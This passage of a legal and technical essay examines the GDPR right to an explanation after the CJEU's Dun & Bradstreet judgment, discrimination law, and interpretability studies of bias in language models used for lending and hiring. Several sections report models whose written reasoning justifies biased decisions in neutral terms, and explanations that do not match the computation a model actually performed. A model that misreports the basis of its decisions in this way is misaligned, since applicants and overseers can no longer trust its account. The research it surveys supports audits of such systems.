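| Mathematical formula | 500 points, plus 3 per €1,000 of income, minus 2 per percentage point of debt, minus 40 per missed payment |
| Value given to her on each factor | +90, −90, −40 |
| Intervals that earn the same value | Any income from €30,000 to €30,999 earns 90 points, if the bank counts only whole thousands |

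The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that she could check the company's account. The list was to include at least 25 comparable cases, not anonymised, according to the advocate general's opinion to the CJEU in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Richard de la Tour, 2024).

She may need them to discover that the bank has given her a false formula. Suppose the bank wants to hide how heavily it penalises missed payments, and claims that everyone starts with 490 points and loses 30 for each missed payment. She would calculate 490 + 90 − 90 − 30 = 460, which is her real score, and have no reason for suspicion. But an applicant with the same income and debts and no missed payments would get 490 points under the false formula, while the bank's records would show 500.

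The Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked how detailed the information had to be, and whether it had to enable CK to contest the decision in a "real, profound and promising way". It asked whether she must be able to check that the decision was actually based on the information the company gave her. It also asked what should happen if such a check would expose trade secrets or other people's data, and whether a court or authority could then examine the material in her place.

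The CJEU put the case on hold until December 2023, when its *SCHUFA* ruling treated a credit agency's score as an automated decision in itself if another company "draws strongly" on it. This affects who has to explain the decision. The phone operator presumably knew only that CK's score was too low, while Dun & Bradstreet had the model. If the duty had fallen on the operator alone, it could have truthfully told CK that her score was too low, and nobody with access to the calculation would have had to explain the score to her.

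### The judgment, paragraph by paragraph

In paragraph 57, the CJEU settles the dispute over whether the GDPR entitles people to have an individual decision explained. It grants "a genuine right to an explanation as to the functioning of the mechanism involved", and of the result. The word "mechanism" probably gives less support for opening the model than it seems to. The judges took the sentence from Richard de la Tour, who was describing automated decision-making in general. They were not asked about a model whose owner can't state its rule, and the expert's list suggests that CK's score came from an ordinary points system.

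Paragraph 58 probably helps them more. It defines the right as a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. A plausible account of how such scores are usually produced would not meet this definition. Model B, for example, deducted points for a reminder fee, while the bank told applicants that they had been refused the loan because of missed payments. On an ordinary reading, the bank would not have explained the procedure it actually applied. The same paragraph also ties the explanation to the purpose of letting the person exercise her rights, including the right to contest the decision. This supports those who think that the appropriate explanation depends on who is asking.

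In paragraph 59, the judges held that neither "a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm" nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. So the formula on the expert's list would not satisfy CK's right by itself, and an attribution graph with hundreds of nodes would fail for the same reason. But the paragraph doesn't forbid technical material, and Richard de la Tour thought a company could voluntarily include it with an explanation. A bank could therefore use a circuit to find out what happened and send the applicant a sentence about it.

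In paragraph 60, the judges quote official guidelines under which companies should find simple ways to convey "the rationale behind, or the criteria relied on" in a decision. The word "rationale" is the closest they come to requiring a justification. But because the criteria are an alternative, a company can apparently list them without defending them. Earlier in the judgment, however, the judges recall that access to data must let people check whether the processing is lawful.

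Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the company used. The complexity of the operations doesn't excuse the company from explaining, so a bank can't defend itself by saying that nobody knows how its neural network works. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must understand *how* the company used her data. That wording isn't in the English text of paragraph 61, and the press release isn't binding, but paragraph 58 seems to require it anyway.

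Paragraph 62 is the best support for the input-output view. There the judges say that, for profiling like CK's, the Vienna court "could" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed almost exactly this in 2017. But the judges don't say that such an explanation describes the procedure actually applied. Our bank could truthfully tell its applicant that she would have got the loan with no missed payment on her record and no reminder fee in her statements. This is true of both model A and model B, although they apply different rules. One can read paragraph 62 as an example of what satisfies paragraph 58, or as addressing only clarity. The first reading is much easier for a national judge to apply and will probably prevail in ordinary cases.

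Under paragraph 63, CK can check the data for errors through her right of access in the opening words of Article 15(1), rather than through the right to an explanation. This matters to the input-output view because Wachter and colleagues valued counterfactuals partly as a way to find wrong entries. A person can now demand both the entries and an explanation that indicates which of them affected the decision.

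In paragraph 64 the judges address the contradiction between the good score and the refusal. If it arose because Dun & Bradstreet never gave CK the profile it had produced for the phone operator, she can demand that profile, since data that a company generates about a person are also her personal data. One could try to extend this to a network's internals. If our bank's network infers from a covering letter that the applicant is a seasonal worker, and an analyst can read that inference from the network's activity, perhaps the applicant can demand to see it too. This would be a bold argument because, unlike a credit profile, the inference is not something the company has written down.

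Paragraph 65 is the part of the ruling that most clearly calls for an account of the computation. It requires the company to explain the difference between the result it told CK about, which it said came from "equal weighting", and the result of the actual profiling. If both calculations used the same data about her, she needs to know what the second did differently, not how different data would have changed her score. With a points system, the company can compare the two formulas. With two neural networks, testing could show which applicants they treat differently, but explaining how the calculations differ might require looking inside both.

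The formal answer in paragraph 66 repeats the requirement to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. It does not mention counterfactuals, so companies do not have to provide them, though a court may still accept them.

### Checking whether the explanation is true

Richard de la Tour had advised the CJEU to go further and hold that CK should be able to check for "an objectively verifiable consistency and causal link" between the company's method and the result. The judges adopted his sentence about the functioning of the mechanism, from the preceding point of his opinion, but left out the causal link. They also did not directly answer the Vienna court's question about whether CK must be able to verify the explanation. Paragraph 63 of the judgment deals only with whether her data are correct.

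Metikoš, who researches the right to an explanation at the University of Amsterdam, argues in *A Procedural Sedative* (2025) that the judgment's main weakness is that people now have a right to an explanation but no right to an accurate one. The company chooses what to say and has an interest in calming the person down. Because the CJEU excludes technical information, outsiders can hardly assess the system themselves.

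The first half of this claim seems too strong. Paragraph 65 requires Dun & Bradstreet to explain the procedure "actually applied", so describing a different one doesn't meet the requirement. But Metikoš is right that CK has no good way to find out whether the explanation is true. She had grounds for suspicion only because the company's account contradicted the refusal, and a more careful company would have sent her a false explanation that matched it.

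Even the expert's 25 comparison cases might not have been enough for a neural network. Models A and B gave identical scores on all 10,000 old applications, so any 25 of them would have fit a false account of model B. Patching the two features would have shown that the account was false, as would a well-chosen test application, but the judgment doesn't give the applicant a right to either check.

Metikoš prefers simple models that people can explain reliably, at least where the stakes are high, and hopes the CJEU will one day interpret Article 86 of the AI Act to require them.

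### Secrets that only a judge may see

Some of this checking could happen without the applicant seeing the material. Under paragraph 74, if an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give the material to the competent authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The CJEU also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a rule, denied access entirely when it would reveal a trade secret, because a country can't decide the outcome of this weighing in advance.

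This procedure seems to provide the expert reader that mechanistic evidence needs. A judge could receive the network's weights in confidence, appoint an expert, as the Vienna court did, and have that expert patch the features mentioned in the bank's letter. The applicant would receive a plain-language explanation that someone independent had checked. This would suit the view that each asker needs a different explanation.

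The wording is narrower than that. The company has to submit information "to be provided to the data subject", and under paragraph 59 a formula alone is not enough for her. A bank could argue that if it doesn't owe the applicant its algorithm, it doesn't have to show the algorithm to a judge under this procedure either. Richard de la Tour came close to this argument when he wrote that the right of access should seldom conflict with trade secrets because it doesn't extend to algorithms. But he also foresaw cases in which the ordinary explanation has too little detail to verify and the missing material is confidential, and thought a court or authority should then see it.

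The judgment also leaves unclear what the judge should do with the material. The Vienna court had asked whether a court could use it to check the company's account, but the CJEU gives courts only the task of deciding how much the person may see. In practice, a judge who has both the formula and the letter would probably notice if they disagreed, since checking takes a few minutes of arithmetic. If the system is a neural network, nobody would notice a disagreement without commissioning an analysis, and the judgment does not direct judges to do so.

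Article 58(1)(e) of the GDPR gives data protection authorities a firmer basis for examining a model's internals. It lets them obtain from a company all the information they need for their tasks, even if the applicant has no right to it. But Metikoš points out that these authorities are already overwhelmed, and expects companies to use the balancing procedure to delay. An authority that struggles to review a points system in reasonable time is unlikely to trace a model's circuits for individual complaints.

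### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal had ruled on similar questions two years earlier, on 4 April 2023, in three cases about ride-hailing platforms (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Netherlands*). Four drivers, three in the UK and one in Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to shut down their accounts on suspicion of fraud. Six others wanted to know how Uber used their data, and a third group asked the same of Ola. The court treated several of the platforms' practices as automated decisions, including assigning rides, setting prices, rating drivers and calculating "fraud probability scores", so it held that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic behind them.

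According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the Uber data case, the court required information complete enough for drivers to understand the reasons for a decision or to challenge it. Uber had sent only a general description. The court rejected the platforms' argument that disclosure would harm their security and reveal trade secrets, according to Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* (despite its title, the cases were about data). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 Uber was still not complying and had to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day.

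A driver accused of fraud needs to know which trips looked suspicious, so that he can explain them. Learning that Uber would have kept him on if his fraud score had been lower wouldn't help him much. In the first round of the litigation, as EU Law Analysis (2021) describes, other drivers argued that the extent of algorithmic control over their work mattered for proving that they were employees. They needed a general account of how the app managed them, rather than an explanation of any one ride. The same article of the GDPR covers both requests, which is good evidence that the explanation needed depends on who is asking. But the court asked for reasons and for information about how the platforms used the drivers' data, neither of which obviously required examining a model's internals.

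Courts and data protection authorities elsewhere in the EU have also heard disputes like these. Metikoš and Ausloos (2025) surveyed them in *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* and found recurring questions about which decisions the right covers, what an explanation must contain, and how to balance the right against other interests. They expect the AI Act's right to explanation to raise the same questions, since it leaves at least as much unspecified.

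### A regulator applies the judgment to neural networks

The CJEU left the details to national courts and authorities, and the Dutch data protection authority has tried to supply them in draft guidance, which it published in April 2026 and consulted on until 26 May. According to PPC Land's *Dutch DPA opens consultation on explaining automated decisions to individuals* (2026), the 31-page draft says that someone who asks about a decision should learn which of their data counted, how much weight each factor had, what the intermediate steps were and how their data relate to the outcome. Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority closes consultation on guidance on right to explanation* describes this last item as the causal link between data and outcome. The draft would restore something like the requirement that Richard de la Tour proposed and the CJEU left out.

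The authority expects a company to set out the "intermediate steps" of a simple model, but it takes a different approach to complex ones, so the phrase isn't necessarily a request to describe circuits. It sorts models into those that people can follow directly, those that techniques such as Shapley values, LIME and counterfactuals can make transparent, and opaque ones, which include large neural networks. It doesn't yet see any technique that explains opaque models well enough, and it cites a study that found none of the available techniques complete enough for a person to check a decision.

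A bank that wants to use a large network for automatic refusals would therefore have to establish beforehand whether it can explain them, and if it can't, it presumably shouldn't use the network for this. The draft counts against the input-output view, since a bank can calculate counterfactuals for any network it can run, and the authority still doesn't consider such models explainable. The authority objects that sufficient techniques don't exist yet, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability might see an opportunity. They would have to show that their methods explain nearly every refusal, and the last published estimate for attribution graphs was about a quarter of prompts.

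The draft also rejects an easier solution, asking a language model to explain itself. If a model answers that the square root of 9 is 3 and explains that 3 times 3 is 9, it has justified the answer without describing how it got there. Lindsey and colleagues found the same gap between explanation and computation when Claude 3.5 Haiku described the school method of addition.

Explanations also have to be readable. In the authority's example of a bad explanation, an applicant learns that she scored high on "FEAT_1_V.0.1". In the improved version, she learns that the amount she asked for had the most significant effect. An Amsterdam district court had already found in 2024 that words such as "may" and "possibly" are too unclear for an explanation. This could be a problem for analysts, who often cannot honestly say more than that a feature possibly stands for financial difficulty.

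### What lawyers found missing

Judges see only the explanations that someone has disputed. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) instead showed explanations to legal experts and asked what was wrong with them. They contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, nine of whom completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each.

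The experts had to imagine they were legal consultants at a bank that refuses loans automatically. The researchers had trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on German credit data, and it classified 81.5% of test cases correctly. Each expert saw a chart of Shapley values averaged over all applicants, plus two of three types of explanation for an individual applicant. The three types were the applicant's own Shapley values, a set of counterfactuals from a program called DiCE, and a pair of rules from a program called LORE, one giving the reason for refusal and the other a way to reverse it. The experts judged the explanations for two applicants, one whom the model had correctly classed as high-risk and one whom it had misclassified.

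| Explanation | Experts who saw it | Enough to contest the decision? | Enough to check that it was lawful and fair? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, all applicants | 9 | No | No |
| Shapley values, one applicant | 8 | Evenly divided | Clearly not |
| Counterfactuals (DiCE) | 6 | Yes, by a small majority | No |
| Rules (LORE) | 4 | No, or unsure | Divided |

Each row covers only four to nine people, so these results are only impressions. But the counterfactuals did best at the task for which the CJEU mentions them, and worse at showing whether the decision was lawful. One expert thought they seemed "great to make a customer happy" but couldn't see how they would help anyone assess the risk of discrimination. The answers hardly changed with whether the model had been right about the customer.

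Most participants found the explanations incomplete and hard to understand, and they wanted plain text alongside the charts. One recommended giving the general explanation before the individual one. Two argued strongly that a bank should add a justification, so that the customer learns both how the model reached its result and why its grounds were acceptable. Another participant disagreed about the purpose of an explanation, saying that it "is not meant for lawfulness".

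State and colleagues used only methods that work from a model's inputs and outputs, so the study can't show how lawyers would respond to a circuit. They would probably find it even harder to read than the charts, and it wouldn't supply the justification that some of them felt was missing. It might help with their doubts about discrimination, though a simple counterfactual can sometimes do that too. The Dutch draft mentions a Finnish man whom a lender had refused automatically. When he asked for an explanation, he learned that he would have got the loan if he had been a woman or if his mother tongue had been Swedish.

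## Discrimination when a model represents race but does not use it

The explanation the Finnish man received is close to proof of discrimination, because it compares him with someone who differs from him only in sex or mother tongue. Whether a lender refused someone because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, is probably the legal question closest to a question about mechanism, so mechanistic findings might be most useful here. However, researchers have found models that represent an applicant's race internally but make almost the same decisions regardless of race, and it isn't obvious what a court should conclude from that.

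### Treatment, impact and the but-for test

American law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank takes 40 points off every Black applicant's score. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that burdens a protected group more, without a good enough reason. For example, a bank may do this by refusing everyone who moved house last year, if Black applicants move more often and having moved does little to predict repayment.

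The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 makes a similar distinction. Direct discrimination is treating a person less favourably, on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, than someone else is or would be treated in a comparable situation. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a certain racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Neither definition mentions intention. Unlike the GDPR, the directive specifies a contrast, because a court may ask how someone else would be treated.

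Courts commonly test for causation by asking whether the outcome would have been different but for the characteristic. Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua (2022), in *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination*, connect this but-for test to the statistics of cause and effect. They start with the total effect of a characteristic:

total effect = P(approval if race is set to Black) − P(approval if race is set to White)

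"Set to" means changing race for the same applicants rather than comparing the Black and White people who happen to apply. Such a comparison can mislead. Berkeley's graduate admissions figures, for example, seemed to show bias against women, but women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants.

The total effect of race on a decision can combine effects through several routes. Suppose a model ignores names but approves 50% of applicants who live outside one district and 30% of those who live inside it. Black and White applicants have the same finances, but more Black applicants live in the district because landlords discriminated against them.

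| Applicants | Live in the district | Approved |
|---|---|---|
| White | 20% | 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 50% = 46% |
| Black | 60% | 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 50% = 38% |

The total effect is −8 percentage points. If a tester changes the name on an application but not the address, the outcome stays the same, so the direct effect is 0 and all 8 points are indirect. These statistical terms don't match the legal ones exactly. A bank that used the district to keep Black borrowers out would be liable for disparate treatment, even though a test that swaps names would find no effect.

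Binkyte and colleagues also propose asking whether the outcome would have been different but for the *algorithm*. If the bank's loan officers used to produce a gap of 12 points, the model has reduced it to 8, but if their gap was 3 points, the model has widened it. Both calculations use only decisions and data about applicants, so neither requires examining the model's internals.

The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in *The Input Fallacy* (2021) that a flexible model can use race without receiving it as an input, because so many other inputs correlate with race. Excluding race can even increase disparities, so Gillis wants regulators to examine outcomes. This is a reason to distrust a lender whose only defence is that it excludes race from its model's inputs. But a model doesn't necessarily discriminate just because it represents race internally.

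### The American rule of July 2026

For almost fifty years, Regulation B recognised disparate impact in lending under the name "effects test". NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers, sets out the old and new wording. Under the old commentary, a practice that disproportionately hurt a protected group could be unlawful even if the lender meant no harm. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that couldn't reasonably be met in a less harmful way.

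That changed on 21 July 2026, and Regulation B now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for the effects test. CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), which announced the rule, argues that the Act forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics and contains no language about effects. The Supreme Court has accepted disparate-impact claims under employment and housing laws that do contain such language, but it has never decided the question for credit. The bureau also worried that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race when they design their policies.

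Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it or other parts of the same package. Many opponents said the effects test matters more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence. Some supporters replied that the ban on disparate treatment is enough because it covers a lender that deliberately uses a proxy for race. The new official commentary likewise treats neutral criteria as lawful unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics" and somebody designed or applied them intending to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis.

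Lenders can still face disparate-impact claims over mortgages under the Fair Housing Act, and over other loans in some states. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's briefing, notes that courts need not defer to the bureau's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Two lawsuits ask courts to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance filed one in Washington in May. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the other on 29 October (announced in Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

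Enforcement now varies greatly between enforcers. The Federal Trade Commission has stopped bringing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). Fourteen state attorneys general have said they will keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending, according to *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026).

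The rule may make evidence of a model's internal grounds more important. Under the effects test, an applicant's lawyer could begin with approval rates and didn't need to know how the model produced them. Under Regulation B, the lawyer now has to show that a criterion works as a proxy for race and that somebody intended this. A mechanistic finding could help show that the criterion is a proxy. Suppose an analyst finds a feature that combines postcode, college and first name, tracks race better than any of them alone, and lowers the score. This would be good evidence of a proxy that nobody could have found by reading the list of inputs.

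But the analyst can't find the bank's intentions in the network. If the feature formed during training on old loan files and no employee knew about it, the bank seems not to be liable under the new commentary. An email showing intent would probably help the applicant more than evidence of a circuit. Her case might be stronger if the bank learned of the feature and kept using the model, but perhaps not by much. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory purpose means acting because of an effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

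The rule therefore makes internal evidence useful to applicants but discourages lenders from producing it, since a bank that never looks for a racial proxy can't easily be accused of keeping one on purpose. In Europe, direct discrimination doesn't depend on intention, so a finding that race drove a refusal would help an applicant much more than it would under this rule.

### Fifteen hundred pairs of mortgage applications

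Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, examined what happens when a model's decisions look fair but its internal activity differs by race. They wrote 1,500 pairs of American mortgage applications and gave them to Gemma-3-12B, a language model with 48 layers and public weights. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, county and ratio of loan to property value, but one had a name associated with White people and the other a name associated with Black people. The model could answer only "A" for approval or "B" for refusal.

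The model approved 409 of the applications with White-associated names (27.27%) and 407 of those with Black-associated names (27.13%). It gave both applications the same answer in 1,478 pairs. In the other 22, it approved only the application with the White-associated name 12 times and only the one with the Black-associated name 10 times. A coin tossed 22 times would give a split at least this uneven 83% of the time. The model approved more people with high credit scores, so it was not answering at random.

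Tripathy and Buckmann then compared the model's internal activity at the end of each prompt, just before it answered. At every layer, they subtracted the activity for the White-associated name from the activity for the Black-associated name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The size of this average difference rose from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies a racial signal and suppresses its influence on the decision.

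The difference grew roughly in proportion to the model's total activity, and was about 1% of that total at both layer 24 and layer 46. But a small difference can matter, so they tested its influence by steering, using the average difference as the direction they added to the model's activity.

At a strength of 1, this would shift an application by the typical difference between the two groups of names. Tripathy and Buckmann used strengths from 5 to 40 on a random sample of 100 pairs, in which the model had approved 32 applicants with White-associated names. They shifted these 32 applications towards the activity typical of Black-associated names. Nearly all the approvals turned into refusals at a strength of 40, somewhere between layers 18 and 24.

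Steering in the later layers had little effect, although the difference was largest there. A further test checked whether this late difference was just noise by adding the difference from layer 46 at layer 24. This reversed every approval at a strength of only 10, which suggests that the late difference carries information relevant to the decision. However, the late difference is also much larger, so a low strength does not necessarily mean a small change.

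Any two names produce somewhat different activity, so the researchers also ran a placebo test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The average differences were much smaller, and steering along them reversed far fewer approvals. The placebo isn't perfect, because multiplying a smaller difference by 40 also gives weaker steering. For approved applicants with Black-associated names, steering by the same amount in the opposite direction had much less effect, which is better evidence that the direction mattered. Steering in either direction rarely changed a refusal into an approval.

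The results for Qwen2.5-14B, which also treated the two groups of names alike, weaken the case that Gemma has a hidden prejudice against Black applicants. In Qwen, steering was most effective at reversing approvals of applicants with *Black*-associated names. If the Gemma result reveals a prejudice against Black people, the same reasoning would seem to show that Qwen is prejudiced against White people. The models may differ only in which unusual internal states lead them to refuse.

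In a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, decisions were again fair and the internal difference again grew, but steering did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where steering had an effect, the model put less than half of its probability on the two permitted answers. Its output was breaking down, so the failed reversals are weak evidence about whether the model is robust.

Tripathy and Buckmann also searched Gemma for a feature that stands for race. They applied sparse autoencoders to four layers. These break activity down into features, much as the substitute networks behind attribution graphs do. They then ranked the features by how strongly their activity varied with the race suggested by the applicant's name, after controlling for the applicant's finances. None of the top features had a recognisable racial meaning. The information may be spread over many features, or the autoencoders,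 with about 16,000 features each, may have been too small to isolate it. An auditor who concluded from this result that the model held no racial information would have been wrong.

### What could change a decision and what did

A court applying the but-for test would find no pattern of disparate treatment in these results, because changing the applicant's apparent race made practically no difference to the approval rate. The experiment can't rule out disparate impact, because Tripathy and Buckmann gave both groups identical finances. Among real applicants, the model's use of credit scores or counties might still burden one group more than the other.

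Individual applicants complicate this a little, because in 12 pairs the model refused someone whom it would have approved under the other name. If one of them sued, the opposite treatment of 10 others would do little to answer the complaint. But the applicant would still have to show that race made the difference, and not an accident of spelling in a borderline case. The obvious check is to try several other names from each group, which doesn't require looking inside the model. If the model approved nearly all the White-associated names and refused nearly all the Black-associated ones, the applicant would have a strong claim.

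The steering result doesn't change the finding for everyone else. If the average difference between the groups is about 1% of the model's activity, then adding 40 times that difference changes the activity by about 40%, which no applicant's name would do. Even the weakest steering added five times the average difference. Steering at these strengths shows that something related to race could reverse a decision, but not whether it did in a particular applicant's case, which is what the applicant needs to know. A human loan officer can often guess an applicant's race from a name, and that isn't discrimination unless the officer acts on the guess.

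Activation patching would test a difference in the model's activity of the size that names produce. An analyst could run a refused applicant's file under a different name, then replace only the race-related part of the activity on the original file with the value from that run.

Even this could mislead in one situation. Suppose layer 20 of a model takes 10 points off an applicant's score for a Black-associated name, and a later layer adds the 10 points back. Patching layer 20 while bypassing the correction would reveal a racial penalty, even though the penalty lowers nobody's final score when the model runs normally. A lawyer would struggle to describe this as treating someone worse. The design would still be alarming in a lending system, because the correction might not work for every kind of application.

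### When realistic details bring the gap back

Something like that may happen in hiring. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave language models CVs that differed in the candidate's apparent race or gender and told them not to discriminate. This instruction kept the models close to even-handed in simple tests. They then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In some tests they also told the models to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

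Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet, as well as open ones, consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men, with gaps of up to 12% in interview rates. Discrimination law protects White men too, so a rejected White man could use the same but-for test. The models' written reasoning would not show him the bias, because it justified the decisions in neutral terms.

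These models are older, but the result is a good reason not to trust Gemma's equal approval rates too much. Tripathy and Buckmann's applications contained six facts each, while a real mortgage file has hundreds. However, Karvonen and Marks found the gaps by comparing outputs, so their study mainly supports more realistic testing from the outside.

Testers also have to decide what to change. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models, none of them recent, estimated each candidate's salary in two roles, ordinary recruiter and senior recruiter. The male versions got higher average estimates in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%. Differences by race were less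 consistent.

But the male and female versions differed in wording as well as in name, title and pronouns. The men's CVs used words such as "decisive" and the women's used words such as "empathetic". When Keita and colleagues separated the effects of these differences on 300 CVs, the name, title and pronouns explained only about a third to three fifths of the gap in the cases where they had a detectable effect. The wording explained the rest. An employer could argue that it is allowed to pay more for decisiveness, and a candidate could reply that people describe equally able men and women differently. The but-for test can't settle this until somebody decides whether to treat the adjectives as part of the candidate's gender or as part of her qualifications.

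### Removing race from the decision

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove the gaps by editing the models' internal activity, which they could do only for models with open weights. To find a direction for race, they averaged a model's activity over prompts about Black people, averaged it separately over prompts about White people, and took the difference. They found a direction for gender the same way. While the model read a CV, they moved its activity along each direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

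Suppose activity along the race direction averages 6 for one group and 2 for the other, so the midpoint is 4. A candidate at 5.5 and a candidate at 1.8 both move to 4, while the rest of their activity stays the same. The model can then no longer use that direction to distinguish them.

This edit reduced the gaps to under 1% in most cases and under 2.5% in all. The models lost little ability, with scores on a general knowledge test falling by less than half a percentage point for two models and by 1 to 3.7% for the Gemma-3 models. The directions came from a separate set of invented prompts, so the edit was not fitted to the CVs used to test it.

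This is much better evidence about the cause of a decision than strong steering, because the models showed a real gap that nearly disappeared when the researchers removed a difference of ordinary size. In one experiment, the researchers also answered a question that testing from the outside would have left open. They took names off the CVs and added membership of a college alumni network, either from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, or from Georgetown or Emory. The models treated the two groups of candidates differently, but this could have been because of the colleges' prestige, location or academic strengths.

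Neutralising the race direction also substantially reduced this gap. That suggests the college mattered partly because it indicated race, which an applicant would need to show to prove that a neutral criterion works as a proxy. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a direction found by averaging can also capture traits correlated with race, such as social class. Still, this is probably the clearest case in which a mechanistic finding could help a discrimination claim. The applicant would still have to prove the employer's intention where the law requires it.

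A second study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), gives less reason to expect such edits to work widely. It tested two small models on invented university and job applications. Gemma 2B admitted 26% more White than Black applicants, a gap of about 15 percentage points. Llama 3.2 3B hired 60% more Asian than White applicants. Both models inferred race from names alone.

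Nguyen and Tan measured Gemma's racial bias on a scale from 0 to 50, where 0 means that applicants with the same qualifications get the same decision regardless of race. Simply telling the model not to discriminate raised its score for admissions from 13.54 to 19.60. Other instructions reduced the score to almost 0, but only because the model then rejected nearly everyone. Such a model would pass a but-for test, but a university could not use it to choose students.

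They then searched for a part of the model's activity that encoded race. Using a method close to patching, they took that part from one applicant's run, put it into another's, and checked whether the decision changed as it would have if the second applicant had the first one's name. The result matched 74% to 85% of the time. When they gave every applicant the average value of this part, Gemma's bias fell by 37% to 57%.

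Roughly half the bias remained after the edit. The edit also changed a large part of Gemma's activity, 500 of its 2,048 dimensions. An edit learned from admissions helped with hiring, but it could fail if the prompt's format changed or the prompt stated the applicant's race outright. An expert who showed a court that race had been neutralised in a test would also have to show that the edit worked on the forms the employer used.

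Editing also raises a legal question, because developers need examples labelled by race to find the direction, and American regulators are suspicious of lenders that take race into account to avoid disparities. The Mortgage Bankers Association makes a related complaint in its lawsuit against New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, which it argues pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). Moving everyone to the same midpoint seems easier to defend than giving one group extra points, because the same rule applies to every applicant. But it can still change who gets the loan, and an applicant who loses out may well sue.

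### When an unused signal still matters

A bank's supervisor may want to know how easily race could affect a model's future decisions, even if it did not affect past ones. Tripathy and Buckmann retrained fewer than 6,000 of Gemma's 12 billion parameters, for less than a dollar of computing time, and the model began to reject applicants with Black-associated names. They also found that changing the model's instructions could create a racial gap in its decisions, even without an instruction to discriminate by race.

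This is useful evidence about risk, but both experiments were designed to produce the bias. Neither compared Gemma with a model that lacked the racial signal, so we can't tell how much the signal contributed to the result. It might be just as easy to train a model to refuse people for an arbitrary trait, such as being called John.

The AI Act will eventually make such questions a matter of legal duty. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to look for, prevent and reduce possible biases in their data, and Article 15 requires the systems to be robust. The omnibus postponed both requirements to December 2027 for credit scoring and hiring. Neither duty depends on an applicant having already suffered discrimination, so a finding about what could go wrong is relevant to these duties in a way that it isn't to a but-for claim.

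Tripathy and Buckmann suggest that regulators could make suppliers prove that adding a demographic difference at the sensitive layers does not systematically change outcomes. Gemma would fail this test because of its behaviour at 40 times the normal difference, even though it treated the two groups of applicants alike. It would be fairer to limit the added difference to something closer to what real names produce, and to compare the result with the effect of random changes of the same size. A supervisor should probably also require the bank to repeat the name-swapping test on realistic files after every change to the model or its instructions. That test costs less to run and measures the harm directly.

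The finding could also matter to a bank's duty of care, its obligation to take reasonable precautions against harm. Suppose a bank learns from an internal report that its model contains a racial signal strong enough to reverse approvals when amplified. The bank then rewrites the model's instructions, skips the name-swapping test because last year's results were fine, and starts refusing Black applicants more often. The report could help show that the bank should have foreseen the problem, though it doesn't show that the bank discriminated against anyone before the change.

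## Incidents, liability and copying: when the question is what happened inside

An investigator asking why the bank's model misread every statement in one file format already knows what happened to the applicants. The investigator still has to find out which part of the system went wrong and whether a repair will last. A mechanistic finding seems much better suited to answering those questions than to explaining one refusal in a letter.

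### What an incident report has to contain

Two sets of EU rules cover the reporting of serious incidents. The code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, applies to the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies sign it voluntarily as a way of meeting their duties under the AI Act. Article 73 of the Act applies to high-risk systems such as credit scoring.

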